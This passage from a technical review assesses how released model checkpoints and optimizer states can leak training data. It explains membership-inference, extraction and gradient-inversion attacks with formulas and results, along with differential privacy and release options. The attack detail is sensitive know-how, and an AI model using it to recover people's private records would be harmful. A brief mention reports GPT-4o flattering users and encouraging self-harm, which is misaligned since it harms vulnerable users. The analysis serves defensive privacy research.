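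A text can be identified as training data and still be very hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' method rated most likely to be training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. Extraction depends heavily on repetition. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating some of them up to 256 times. The risk depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the dataset, so a password that appears once is safer among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion.

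Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and developers often train on them several times. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tests whether a given note was in the training data of Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on synthetic clinical notes. It reports AUCs of 0.74 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.77 for the one with 70 billion. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen notes, the test identified 12% of the training notes for the smaller model. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) gave attackers a summary of a person's symptoms and measured how often they could recover other details. They recovered 4.4% to 4.8% of email addresses from fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models. The increase in recovery over the base model was generally greater in larger models.

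### What a second set of weights adds

A training run changes the weights one small update at a time, so the difference between two checkpoints is the sum of the updates between them. For plain gradient steps from step $a$ to step $b$, it is

$$\theta_b-\theta_a=-\sum_{t=a+1}^{b}\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(B_t;\theta_{t-1})$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$. Each text in those batches contributed to the difference, so its own gradient step will tend to point the same way. Someone who has both checkpoints can compute that gradient for any text and compare.

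*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses averages to explain why two releases can reveal more than one. Suppose a company reports an average salary of £40,000 for 99 employees, hires one more, and then reports £40,300 for 100. The new employee earns $100\times40{,}300-99\times40{,}000=£70{,}000$. The second average alone would reveal almost nothing about any one person. If the company had hired 50 people between reports, the same method would give only their average salary.

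Recovering a text by subtracting two checkpoints is harder than recovering a salary by subtracting two totals, because each gradient depends on the weights at that step and optimizers such as Adam rescale it. But a shorter interval should help in both cases, since each text accounts for more of the change in the weights when the model trained on fewer texts between the checkpoints.

### Finding data that would do the same job

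Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, applied this idea to fine-tuning data. Their attacker has the base weights $\theta_0$, the fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$ and a pool of public text $D$, but none of the real training data. The attacker looks for a set of texts $B$ whose combined gradient step points from the base weights towards the fine-tuned ones. With the sign written for an ordinary gradient step, the objective is

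$$\max_{B\subseteq D}\;\sum_{x\in B}-\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on 10,000 examples from AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics. Their pool was 10,000 Wikipedia passages. First, the fine-tuned model assigned a topic to each passage. The program then computed a gradient for each one, using only the model's last layer to save memory, and picked 1,000 passages one at a time, scoring each by the running total of gradients. Finally, the researchers trained a new model on the chosen passages and tested its accuracy. They repeated this for two other tasks:

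| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | True training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Without the running total, the program took the 1,000 passages with the highest individual scores, and accuracy on AG News fell to 48.0%, lower than with random selection. Morris and colleagues suggest that the top passages were too similar to one another.

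The method finds useful substitutes for the training data but does not reconstruct it. None of the selected passages was a real training example, and for AG News their vocabulary overlapped with the true data only slightly more than that of random passages (85.0% compared with 82.3%). The fine-tuned model labelled the random passages too, so the gain of about 14 points comes from the selection. A real attacker might get worse results than those in the table, because the researchers trained each new model for 100 passes and used a validation set to choose the best version.

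The results also improved when Morris and colleagues added true training examples to the pool. An attacker who suspects that a developer used a particular leaked dataset might be able to find parts of it this way. However, random selection would also pick more true examples from such a pool, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that the method can identify them.

Some researchers have tried to reconstruct training images directly from a model's weights. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) cites evidence that the results depend heavily on random starting values, and that the methods can produce plausible examples that were never in the training data. Text is even harder to reconstruct because a program can't adjust a word by a tiny amount, as it can a pixel.

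#### Whether intermediate checkpoints help

Morris and colleagues describe having only the first and last weights as "a significant disadvantage". The gradient for a text may point in a different direction later in training than it did at the start, and intermediate checkpoints would show how it changed. Morris and colleagues instead used points along the straight line between the base and fine-tuned weights.

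In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared such substitutes with real checkpoints. They were trying to recover how much of a model's training data came from each source, which many companies keep secret. They fine-tuned BERT and a small GPT-2 on 40 known mixtures of categories such as news topics, using 5,000 examples each time. At 15 points along the line, they measured how strongly sample texts from each category pushed the model towards its final weights. A small network then converted these measurements into estimated proportions.

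The table gives the average error per category, in percentage points:

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal proportions | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Check which sample texts the model learned to predict better | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with real checkpoints | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| WARP with points on a straight line | 4.7 | 10.4 |

The real checkpoints did worse. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because a real training path is noisier than a straight line. The result is evidence against a large benefit from intermediate checkpoints, but it isn't conclusive, because WARP only measures the direction from a checkpoint to the final weights. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints instead would isolate the data from one short stretch of training.

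WARP also needs a list of the possible sources and sample texts from each. The best results came from a network trained on other models whose mixtures the researchers already knew. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work on a large language model with several training stages and dozens of sources.

### Reading the data order from rare tokens

Very early checkpoints can reveal something definite about the training data. A token's row in the embedding table gets no gradient from the data until the token first appears in a batch, so apart from weight decay it stays unchanged. (This works for models like Pythia that have a separate table for producing output. If a model uses the same table for both purposes, every row gets a gradient at every step.)

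Most of Pythia's tokens appear in the first batch. The rest are rare, and which ones have still not appeared after a few steps depends on how the developer shuffled the data. Tang and colleagues used this as a fingerprint of the data order. They listed the rows that had not changed at each early checkpoint and compared the lists from two models, $U_A$ and $U_B$, using

$$J=\frac{|U_A\cap U_B|}{|U_A\cup U_B|}$$

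Suppose the rare tokens still unchanged at step 4 are *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* in one model and *q*, *r* and *t* in another. The lists share two of their five distinct tokens, so $J=0.4$. Two models trained on the same batches should score 1.

Tang and colleagues checked the method against the shuffled data that EleutherAI had used for Pythia. It correctly identified which tokens had appeared, except in one case, where some updates were too small for the 16-bit files to record. They then found that three PolyPythias models had not been trained on data in the order their documentation gave. Separately, they found faulty starting weights in other models in the suite.

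Only checkpoints from near the start of a run provide this fingerprint, because by the end nearly every token has appeared and the table no longer shows when. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, but Ai2's Olmicro models have none between the start and step 1,000, by which point most of the rare tokens have probably appeared and weight decay has changed the other rows. Even with Pythia, the fingerprint shows only that a word or part of a word appeared during certain steps. It is useful for checking whether two runs used the same data in the same order, but it reveals very little about any document.

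The same reasoning suggests a more serious leak from fine-tuning, though Tang and colleagues did not test it. If a developer fine-tunes all of a model's weights on a small private dataset, the rows that differ from the base model's may reveal every token in that dataset, including parts of unusual surnames or drug names. Shared tables, strong weight decay or a fine-tuning method that doesn't update the table would prevent this. An attacker would need only the base model and the fine-tuned one, so intermediate checkpoints would add only roughly when each token first appeared.

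### Comparing a model before and after an update

Membership tests also improve when the attacker can compare two versions of a model. Jagielski and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,000 pictures of clothing, then updated it with 10 more. The best test that used only the updated classifier could tell the new pictures from unseen ones with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A test that also used the earlier version reached 79% by looking for the pictures on which the error had fallen most. With 320 new pictures, this test's accuracy dropped to 70%.

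An attacker with a longer series can also learn when a record entered the data. Jagielski and colleagues updated another image classifier eight times and tested whether an attacker could tell if a picture was in any of the updates and, if so, which one. Their method was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

Comparing versions can even help an attacker who doesn't know what to look for. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, searched for phrases that had become more likely after an update. If $M$ and $M'$ are the probabilities before and after, the score of a phrase with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ is

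$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[M'(t_i\mid t_1\dots t_{i-1})-M(t_i\mid t_1\dots t_{i-1})\big]$$

Researchers trained a small language model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics added. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two models ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second. That phrase appeared six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. A search using only the updated model did not find it among the top 10,000 results.

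The same comparison can expose data that a developer has deleted. If someone asks a company to remove their messages and the company publishes a model retrained without them, anyone who kept the old version can look for phrases that have become less likely. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) tested this on Phi-1.5, a small language model. Attackers extracted 7.0% of the deleted answers using the old model alone, 0.5% using the new one alone and 12.0% using both. When the developer used approximate unlearning methods instead of retraining, having both models raised the rate only to between 7.3% and 9.0%. Most of the exposure therefore comes from the old model, but the deletion can make it worse. Publishing checkpoints from just before and just after an unlearning stage would allow the same comparison.

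#### The base model is often the second checkpoint

For a fine-tuned model, attackers usually have two versions already, because the base model is public. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses both to test whether a text was in the training data. Both versions tend to predict easy words correctly, so the method compares them at positions where the fine-tuned model still predicts the wrong token. If the text was in the training data, fine-tuning has usually made the correct token more likely at those positions.

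Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used a similar comparison to extract instruction data. Their attacker knows all or part of either the instruction or the response and tries to recover the other. Comparing the fine-tuned model with a base model improved reconstruction by an average of 9.96% over prompting the fine-tuned model alone. The attack worked better with the model's actual base, but it also worked with a different one. Publishing a fine-tuned version of a public model already allows these leaks. Releasing checkpoints from the middle of fine-tuning would increase them only by dividing the data into smaller groups.

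The number of examples between checkpoints varies enormously:

| Versions compared | New training examples between them |
|---|---|
| Clothing classifier before and after an update | 10 to 320 |
| Reddit model before and after adding newsgroup messages | 940 |
| Pythia at steps 1 and 2 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning on AG News | 10,000 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart | 1,024,000 |

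Most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are therefore separated by about a million passages, and each passage contributes very little to the difference between them. None of the experiments on updated models described here covers a gap that large in a language model. Choi and colleagues found that, on average, Pythia fits text best at the first checkpoint after training on it. A test could use this by examining each passage at several checkpoints, but the effect is much harder to detect in a single passage than in an average across many.

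### Text that the final model has forgotten

An attacker can also run an extraction attack on each checkpoint separately. If a model memorises a text early in training and later forgets it, the early checkpoint may still reproduce it. Releasing only the final weights avoids this risk.

In Biderman and colleagues' forecasting work, the finished version of the largest Pythia model no longer reproduced 8% of the passages that one of its early checkpoints had memorised. That share probably overstates the loss of truly memorised text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment on 1,000 sequences that the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reproduced at step 90,000. The share it could reproduce was highest at that step and varied at other checkpoints. But a new model that had never trained on the sequences also reproduced a significant share of them. Some of the sequences were boilerplate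 that a model could guess, and a model can stop guessing a passage without having forgotten anything private.

Email addresses are a clearer test because they are much harder to guess. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text after inserting real addresses from the Enron email archive, each only once. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run and gave each checkpoint 25,000 prompts of ordinary web text. The model kept memorising some addresses and forgetting others throughout the run, so anyone with the whole series could collect more addresses than from any single checkpoint.

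Some addresses became extractable only long after the model had trained on them, and some forgotten ones became extractable again. This usually happened after the model trained on text containing similar names, so training on one person's details could expose another's. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address first became extractable after a delay. When they repeated the relevant stretch of training without the text containing matching names, only 10 of those addresses could still be extracted. An earlier checkpoint is therefore not always more dangerous than a later one, and testing only the final model can miss addresses that other checkpoints reveal.

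Publishing early checkpoints can also undo a privacy measure. In six training runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues inserted sensitive text at different stages and found that the model could forget the text if it did not appear again. Like Lesci and colleagues, they recommend putting sensitive data early in a run. A developer who follows this advice and then publishes the whole series releases checkpoints from before the model forgot the data.

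### Who is exposed

These methods reveal little about Pythia or OLMo that isn't already public, because anyone can search their published training data. Researchers test attacks on these models because they can check the results against that data. If a developer later withdrew part of a dataset, these methods could still recover some of it from checkpoints people had already downloaded.

The risk is greater for a developer that trained on private messages, medical records or licensed text. For pretraining, the best-supported danger of releasing a series is that someone could extract text the final model has forgotten, particularly text that appeared many times in one part of the run. The developer can measure this danger before release by running the same extraction tests on every checkpoint it plans to publish. Borkar and colleagues also recommend testing for data from all earlier training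 stages, since fine-tuning can make personal details from pretraining extractable again.

Small fine-tuning datasets are the most exposed. If a developer trained on 10,000 examples once and released ten evenly spaced checkpoints, they would be only 1,000 examples apart. An attacker could compare ten short stretches of training instead of one long one, and search each checkpoint for text the model later forgot. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the weights, would reduce the danger but also lower the model's quality somewhat. A developer that doesn't use it could publish only the finished fine-tuned model, but if the base model is public, attackers could still compare the two, which worked in most of these experiments.

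## Recovering training data from optimizer states

An optimizer state records gradients more directly than the difference between two checkpoints does. Adam's first average is a weighted sum of recent gradients, with known weights, while the difference between checkpoints is a sum of updates that the optimizer has already rescaled. No published attack on a released optimizer state appears to exist, so any estimate of the risk has to rely on how the averages are computed and on the results of attacks on gradients that people share for other reasons.

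### What two states reveal

Both of Adam's averages start at zero, so after the first training step they are

$$m_1=(1-\beta_1)\,g_1,\qquad v_1=(1-\beta_2)\,g_1^2$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$, multiplying $m_1$ by ten gives the gradient of the first batch. If the developer clipped that gradient, the result is a scaled-down copy that points the same way. The weights reveal much less, because Adam's first step moves every weight by almost exactly the learning rate. Two weights with gradients of 0.02 and −0.0003 move equally far in opposite directions, while $m_1$ stores 0.002 and −0.00003. In Pythia, the learning rate was zero at the first step, so the weights didn't reveal even the signs of the gradients.

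Later states mix many gradients, but two consecutive states are enough to isolate the newest one:

$$g_t=\frac{m_t-\beta_1 m_{t-1}}{1-\beta_1}=10\,m_t-9\,m_{t-1}$$

If the average for one weight goes from 0.004 to 0.005, the new gradient was 10 × 0.005 − 9 × 0.004 = 0.014. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same subtraction, with the same factors, on running averages that some image models keep of their activations. In 32-bit optimizer files like those that *LLMTailor* (2026) describes, rounding in the subtraction adds an error of only about a millionth of the average.

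Developers rarely publish consecutive states. For states $k$ steps apart, the relation becomes

$$m_t-\beta_1^k\,m_{t-k}=(1-\beta_1)\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\beta_1^j\,g_{t-j}$$

After 1,000 steps, the older state's weight in the newer one is $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$, which is too small to leave a trace. Even after 160 steps, its contribution is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit number. Most of Olmicro's saves are 1,000 steps apart, so subtracting one of its first averages from another doesn't help an attacker. The start of Pythia's 1-billion-parameter run is an exception, because EleutherAI's raw files include the averages at steps 1 and 2, and anyone can use them to work out the gradients of the first two batches.

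The second average, $v$, can retain information from further back. With Kingma and Ba's default of $\beta_2=0.999$, a state keeps 37% of the value $v$ had 1,000 steps earlier. Given both states, subtracting that 37% from the later $v$ would leave a weighted sum of the squared gradients from the steps in between. But squaring removes the gradients' signs, and a sum over a thousand batches reveals little about any one text.

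Muon's momentum buffer works like Adam's first-moment average. After one step it equals the first gradient, and at later steps $M_t-0.95M_{t-1}$ gives the newest gradient. Older gradients fade more slowly than in Adam, so the last ten steps account for only 40% of the buffer's total weight.

### What one state reveals

With $\beta_1=0.9$, a single state mostly reflects the last few dozen steps. The token counts here are for Pythia:

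| Most recent steps | Share of the weighting in $m$ | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.1 million |
| 10 | 65% | 21 million |
| 20 | 88% | 42 million |
| 44 | 99% | 92 million |

Ten training steps cover 0.007% of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. Each batch holds 1,024 passages, so a passage from the newest batch has about one ten-thousandth of the total weighting.

The second average, $v$, is probably even less specific to particular texts. Eichin and colleagues estimated it for Pythia using text outside the batches they were studying. If a weight's gradient has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across passages, its expected square for a batch of $B$ passages is $\mu^2+\sigma^2/B$. This value depends on the data in general, not on which passages were in the batch. If their estimate is close, $v$ contains little information about particular recent texts.

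Rare tokens are different in models like Pythia, where a token's embedding row gets a gradient only when the token appears. Suppose a token appeared in a single batch, $j$ steps before the save, and not for a long time before that. With $\beta_2=0.95$, every number in its row satisfies

$$\frac{m^2}{v}=\frac{(0.1\times0.9^{\,j})^2}{0.05\times0.95^{\,j}}\approx0.2\times0.853^{\,j}$$

The gradient cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio shows how many steps ago the token appeared. A ratio of 0.2 means the token was in the newest batch, and 0.09 means it appeared five steps earlier. Unlike the fingerprint from early checkpoints, this method could work on a checkpoint saved at any point in training. It would matter most in fine-tuning, where a batch may contain only a few texts.

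### From a gradient back to text

Gradient inversion means working backwards from a gradient to the data that produced it. Researchers study it mainly because of federated learning, in which organisations such as hospitals train a shared model by exchanging gradients instead of their data. Early attacks started with a guessed input and adjusted it until its gradient matched the real one. This worked much better for images than for text.

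*DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that tests tokens directly. If a layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $Y$, the gradient of the error $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}=X^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Y}$$

Each column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, one vector per token in the batch. For example, if the vectors have three entries and the batch has two tokens, all the columns lie in the plane that contains the two tokens' vectors, so a token whose vector lies outside that plane was not in the batch. The attack checks the whole vocabulary this way, then uses the next layer to find which sequences of the remaining tokens fit.

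With three tokens, the columns would fill the whole space and every token would pass. The method therefore fails once the number of tokens reaches the hidden dimension, which is the length of the vector that represents each token. In GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the attack recovered batches of 32 short sentences almost perfectly but little or nothing from batches of 128. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has a hidden dimension of 4,096, it recovered even batches of 128 almost fully.

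Newer attacks work with larger batches or less precise gradients. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences and chooses the few whose gradients best add up to the observed one. It was tested on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with batches of 16 film reviews, cut off at 512 tokens. On a scale where 100 means every word is right and in order, it scored 76.4 and DAGER scored 31.6. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) was tested on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with four sequences of 16 tokens. Rounding the gradients to 16 bits lowered its word-overlap score only from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. Storing published averages in 16 bits would therefore be a weak defence.

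Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, went well beyond the limit set by the hidden dimension. Their attack works in rounds, each of which finds sentences whose gradients match the total, subtracts those gradients and searches what remains. With 128 film-review sentences and a 160-million-parameter Pythia, the first round found 51 sentences and seven more rounds found another 49, all exactly right. They recovered no complete sentences with DAGER or with their own version of Li and Li's attack. DAGER's result is partly due to counting only complete sentences, since it can't recover a sentence's last token when the model is trained to predict the next one.

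| Batch | Model | Tokens | Multiple of hidden dimension | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 short sentences | GPT-2 | 391 in one example | 0.5 | Almost all the text |
| 128 sentences | Pythia 160M | 2,048 | 2.7 | 100 sentences |
| 512 sentences | Pythia 160M | 8,192 | 10.7 | 42 sentences |
| One pretraining batch | Pythia 160M | 2.1 million | 2,700 | Not tried |

A pretraining batch is far too large for these attacks. Even with a hidden dimension of 4,096, one Pythia batch is 512 times too large for DAGER's test. Shrikanth and colleagues say their method is limited partly because the number of distinct tokens must not exceed the width of one of the model's inner layers. That width is typically a few thousand to tens of thousands, and a pretraining batch contains most of the vocabulary. A saved average also mixes dozens of batches.

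Fine-tuning is much closer to the attackable range. Eight clinical notes of 256 tokens make a batch of 2,048 tokens, half the hidden dimension of the smaller Llama 2. The optimizer state from the first step, or any two consecutive states, would let an attacker isolate one such batch. The final state alone is harder to attack because it mainly reflects the last ten batches, which together hold 20,480 tokens, five times the hidden dimension. Shorter texts or smaller batches would bring it within range.

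The final state also helps the attacker because the learning rate is usually close to zero by then. The gradients in the average were therefore all computed at nearly the same weights that the developer published, and the average resembles the gradient of one large batch in which older texts count for less. Unequal weighting does not necessarily stop an attack. When Shrikanth and colleagues weighted participants by the size of their data, they recovered 101 of the 128 sentences, and clipping the gradients made no difference either.

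#### Why the averages reveal more than the weights

Shrikanth and colleagues also tested their attack on an update made with Adam. Their attacker sees the shared model before and after one step and works out the gradient from the change. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences from plain gradient steps but none from Adam's first step, because that step keeps little more than the signs of the gradient. They caution that an attack designed for Adam might still succeed.

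*MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack that does. It targets LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With Adam, the attack recovered every token of 16-token texts and 78% of the tokens in 32-token texts, compared with 79% for plain gradient steps. It looks for a gradient that is a scaled copy of a token's vector, which is recognisable even after Adam has changed the sizes of its entries.

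Adam's step therefore blocks some attacks but not others. Publishing $m_1$ would remove this obstacle, because it contains the plain gradient on which Shrikanth and colleagues' attack succeeded. In this case, releasing the optimizer state with the weights is riskier than releasing the weights alone.

### Checking for a known text

To check whether the developer trained on a text they already have, an attacker can compute the text's gradient at the published weights and take its dot product with $m$. If the text was in a recent batch, its gradient is part of $m$ and raises the dot product.

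A rough model shows when this could work. Assume that all texts have gradients of equal length, pointing in unrelated directions in a space of $D$ dimensions, and that each batch holds $B$ texts. For a text in the newest batch, the result should exceed the average for unseen texts by about

$$z\approx\sqrt{(1-\beta_1^2)\,\frac{D}{B}}=\sqrt{0.19\,\frac{D}{B}}$$

standard deviations. For a text from $j$ steps earlier, the excess is $0.9^j$ times as large. A clear signal of three standard deviations needs a $D$ of about 760 for batches of 16 texts, and about 48,500 for batches of 1,024.

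A model with a billion weights has room for far more directions than that, but the gradients of different texts overlap heavily, so the effective $D$ could be much smaller. Nobody appears to have measured how well the test works. This is worth doing because the published membership tests on Pythia's weights did no better than guessing, and this one might succeed on pretraining batches much too large for gradient inversion. It would cover only the last few dozen steps before each save. Researchers could try it on Pythia's 1-billion-parameter run, which has everything they need: weights and averages from the same steps, the training data and their order.

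### Which optimizer's final weights leak most

The choice of optimizer also affects how much the final weights reveal. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, October 2026) compared Muon, Adam and plain gradient descent (SGD) on small image classifiers, most of them trained on 500 images. The attacker in the study sees only the final weights, not intermediate checkpoints or optimizer states.

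The attack relies on training that continues until the error is almost zero. At that point, the final weights and the gradients of the images that the classifier only just gets right approximately satisfy a known equation, and the attacker searches for images that fit it. For SGD, the equation involves the relative sizes of all the weights. For Muon it involves the strongest directions in each weight matrix, and for Adam only which weights are largest and what signs they have. The table gives the similarity between the 30 best reconstructions and the real images, where a score above 0.4 means that a person could recognise the image:

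| Optimizer | Handwritten digits | Photographs, two classes | Photographs, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.431 | 0.551 | 0.534 |
| SGD | 0.346 | 0.229 | 0.383 |
| Adam | 0.249 | 0.138 | 0.207 |

Adam's scores stayed low across the sample sizes and network shapes tested. Muon's lead over SGD is less certain, because it is partly due to SGD's slower training. With 100 photographs and both models trained to a lower error, Muon scored 0.698 and SGD scored 0.623.

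The ranking may not apply to large language models, which train on most texts about once and never get close to zero error. It also doesn't cover optimizer states. A developer that chose Adam for the privacy of its final weights would lose some of that privacy by publishing Adam's averages, which store recent gradients directly.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the main defence that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one training example can change the probability of anything the developer releases. For any two datasets $Z$ and $Z'$ that differ in one example, and any set $S$ of possible results, the training procedure $A$ must satisfy

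$$P[A(Z)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(Z')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails. To achieve this, the training program clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the total before passing it to the optimizer:

$$\tilde g_t=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_C(g_{t,i})+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

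The standard analysis assumes that an attacker sees every noisy gradient $\tilde g_t$ and adds up the privacy loss from every step. The weights and both of Adam's averages are calculated from those gradients, and no further calculation on them can weaken the guarantee. A developer can therefore publish every checkpoint and optimizer state without changing the stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. An attacker could recover $\tilde g_t$ by subtracting consecutive states, but the analysis already assumes that the attacker has it.

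The guarantee depends on keeping the noise secret. A full training state includes random seeds, and someone who had the seed for the noise could regenerate and subtract it. Many analyses also assume the attacker doesn't know which examples went into each batch, so publishing the data order could invalidate the stated figures. A developer that trains this way can release the weights and averages but should leave out the seeds and the data order, even though that prevents outsiders from resuming the run exactly.

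Adding noise without this accounting gives no such guarantee. Every noise level that Shrikanth and colleagues tested stopped exact recovery. But Kalikman and colleagues still got a word-overlap score of 71 on single sequences when the noise was too weak to noticeably reduce the accuracy of a model trained with it.

#### Guarantees that assume hidden steps

Some analyses assume that the attacker sees only the final weights. They can give a smaller $\varepsilon$ for the same amount of noise, because later steps partly mask what earlier ones revealed. If a developer relied on such an analysis and then published checkpoints or optimizer states, the smaller $\varepsilon$ would no longer hold, and the developer would have to use the larger one from the standard analysis. Publishing even the final optimizer state could break the assumption, since that state contains information about the last noisy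 gradients that the final weights may not.

It is unclear how much hiding the intermediate steps of training protects a neural network's training data. Researchers have tested this by inserting a gradient designed to be as easy as possible to detect. Releasing only the final model gave no extra privacy when they inserted the gradient at every step. It did help when they inserted the gradient less often, though less than it does for simpler kinds of model.

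VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025, is a larger-scale example of a model with a privacy guarantee. Google trained it from scratch with differential privacy and states an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Apart from the allowance for $\delta$, adding or removing one sequence can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely. Someone whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection. Because the guarantee comes from the standard analysis, Google could also publish VaultGemma's checkpoints and optimizer states without changing these figures, as long as it kept the noise and the choice of batches secret. Differential privacy reduced the model's quality, and Google put its performance roughly level with that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

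## Choosing what to release, when and to whom

Google is free to publish VaultGemma's checkpoints because of a decision it made before training began. Most developers decide what to release after training, and they have more options than publishing everything or nothing.

| Option | Research that remains possible | Risk that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Publish checkpoints only for smaller models | Most work on internal features, which uses models with 1 billion parameters or fewer | Misuse of a capable model without its safeguards |
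| Publish checkpoints from pretraining but not post-training | Dating when most abilities form | Exposure of small fine-tuning datasets, and release of nearly finished models that don't refuse |
| Space checkpoints further apart | Finding the rough order in which skills appear | Identifying texts by comparing neighbouring checkpoints |
| Leave out optimizer states | Nearly all measurements on checkpoints | Recovery of recent training text from gradients |
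| Wait a year or more | Everything except work on current models | Loss of trade secrets, and misuse if other open models have caught up |
| Admit only vetted researchers | Whatever the admitted researchers choose to study | Most of the above, unless someone leaks a copy |

Closely spaced weight checkpoints are most useful at the start of a run, when the model changes fastest and can do little harm. Optimizer states reveal the most about the training data when they are closely spaced, because anyone with two consecutive states can compute the exact gradient of a batch. A developer with private data could therefore publish weights from steps 1, 2 and 4 but no optimizer states from those steps.

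A developer could also clear private data from an optimizer state before publishing it by ending the run with some training on public text. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, about 325 steps would shrink the private batches' contribution to both moving averages below the rounding error of a 32-bit number. With $\beta_2=0.999$, it would take about 16,600 steps. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it would not remove what the weights have memorised.

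Delaying a release reduces some risks more than others. A learning-rate schedule loses its commercial value once competitors have moved on to other methods, and a model's potential for misuse matters less once equally capable models are public. Delay doesn't offer the same protection for a patient's diagnosis in the training data, because it is just as private a year later.

### A release is permanent

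A developer can add files to a release later but cannot recall the ones people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update in April, outside testers found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) traces many risks of open models to this loss of control. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) adds that recipients can pass files on, so a release to a few people may become public.

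This is a reason to publish in stages, starting with the least sensitive files, and to consider future attacks. No attack on a released optimizer state is known today, but a file published now will still be in circulation when someone devises one.

However, irreversibility is an argument against every release, including harmless ones, and waiting has downsides too. Olmicro came out more than three years after Pythia, and in between, researchers who wanted a full series of checkpoints from small models of several sizes often had to use an outdated suite.

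### The case for publishing everything

EleutherAI, LLM360 and Ai2 want outsiders to be able to study, check and change a model at every stage of its training. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*, which also sets out Ai2's position, lists OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 among the few projects that aim to document every detail so that others can reproduce the model. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) turn this ideal into a formal standard in *The Model Openness Framework*. They hope it will discourage "openwashing", the practice of calling a model open while holding back most of what went into it.

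Their best argument is that nobody knows in advance who will find something important. *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a developer who selects researchers by priority subject may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. For example, Tang and colleagues found the faults in PolyPythias while studying how one model passes a preference for a particular animal to another, and a vetting committee might not have approved that project.

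The evidence for this argument comes from fairly small models trained on public data, where full publication exposes little. It doesn't show that a developer should publish checkpoints that lack a safeguard the finished model needs to be safe. Public data can cause problems too. According to Interconnects, only part of Dolma, one of Ai2's training datasets, is entirely free of questions about copyright and personal data.

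### The case for restricted access

Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system. People can copy and alter a model as information, or use it as a tool through an interface that the developer controls. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information is a poor way to prevent misuse, because no amount of it allows the good uses while ruling out the bad ones.

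Microsoft released its chatbot DialoGPT without the code that generates text because the developers worried about offensive output. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot.

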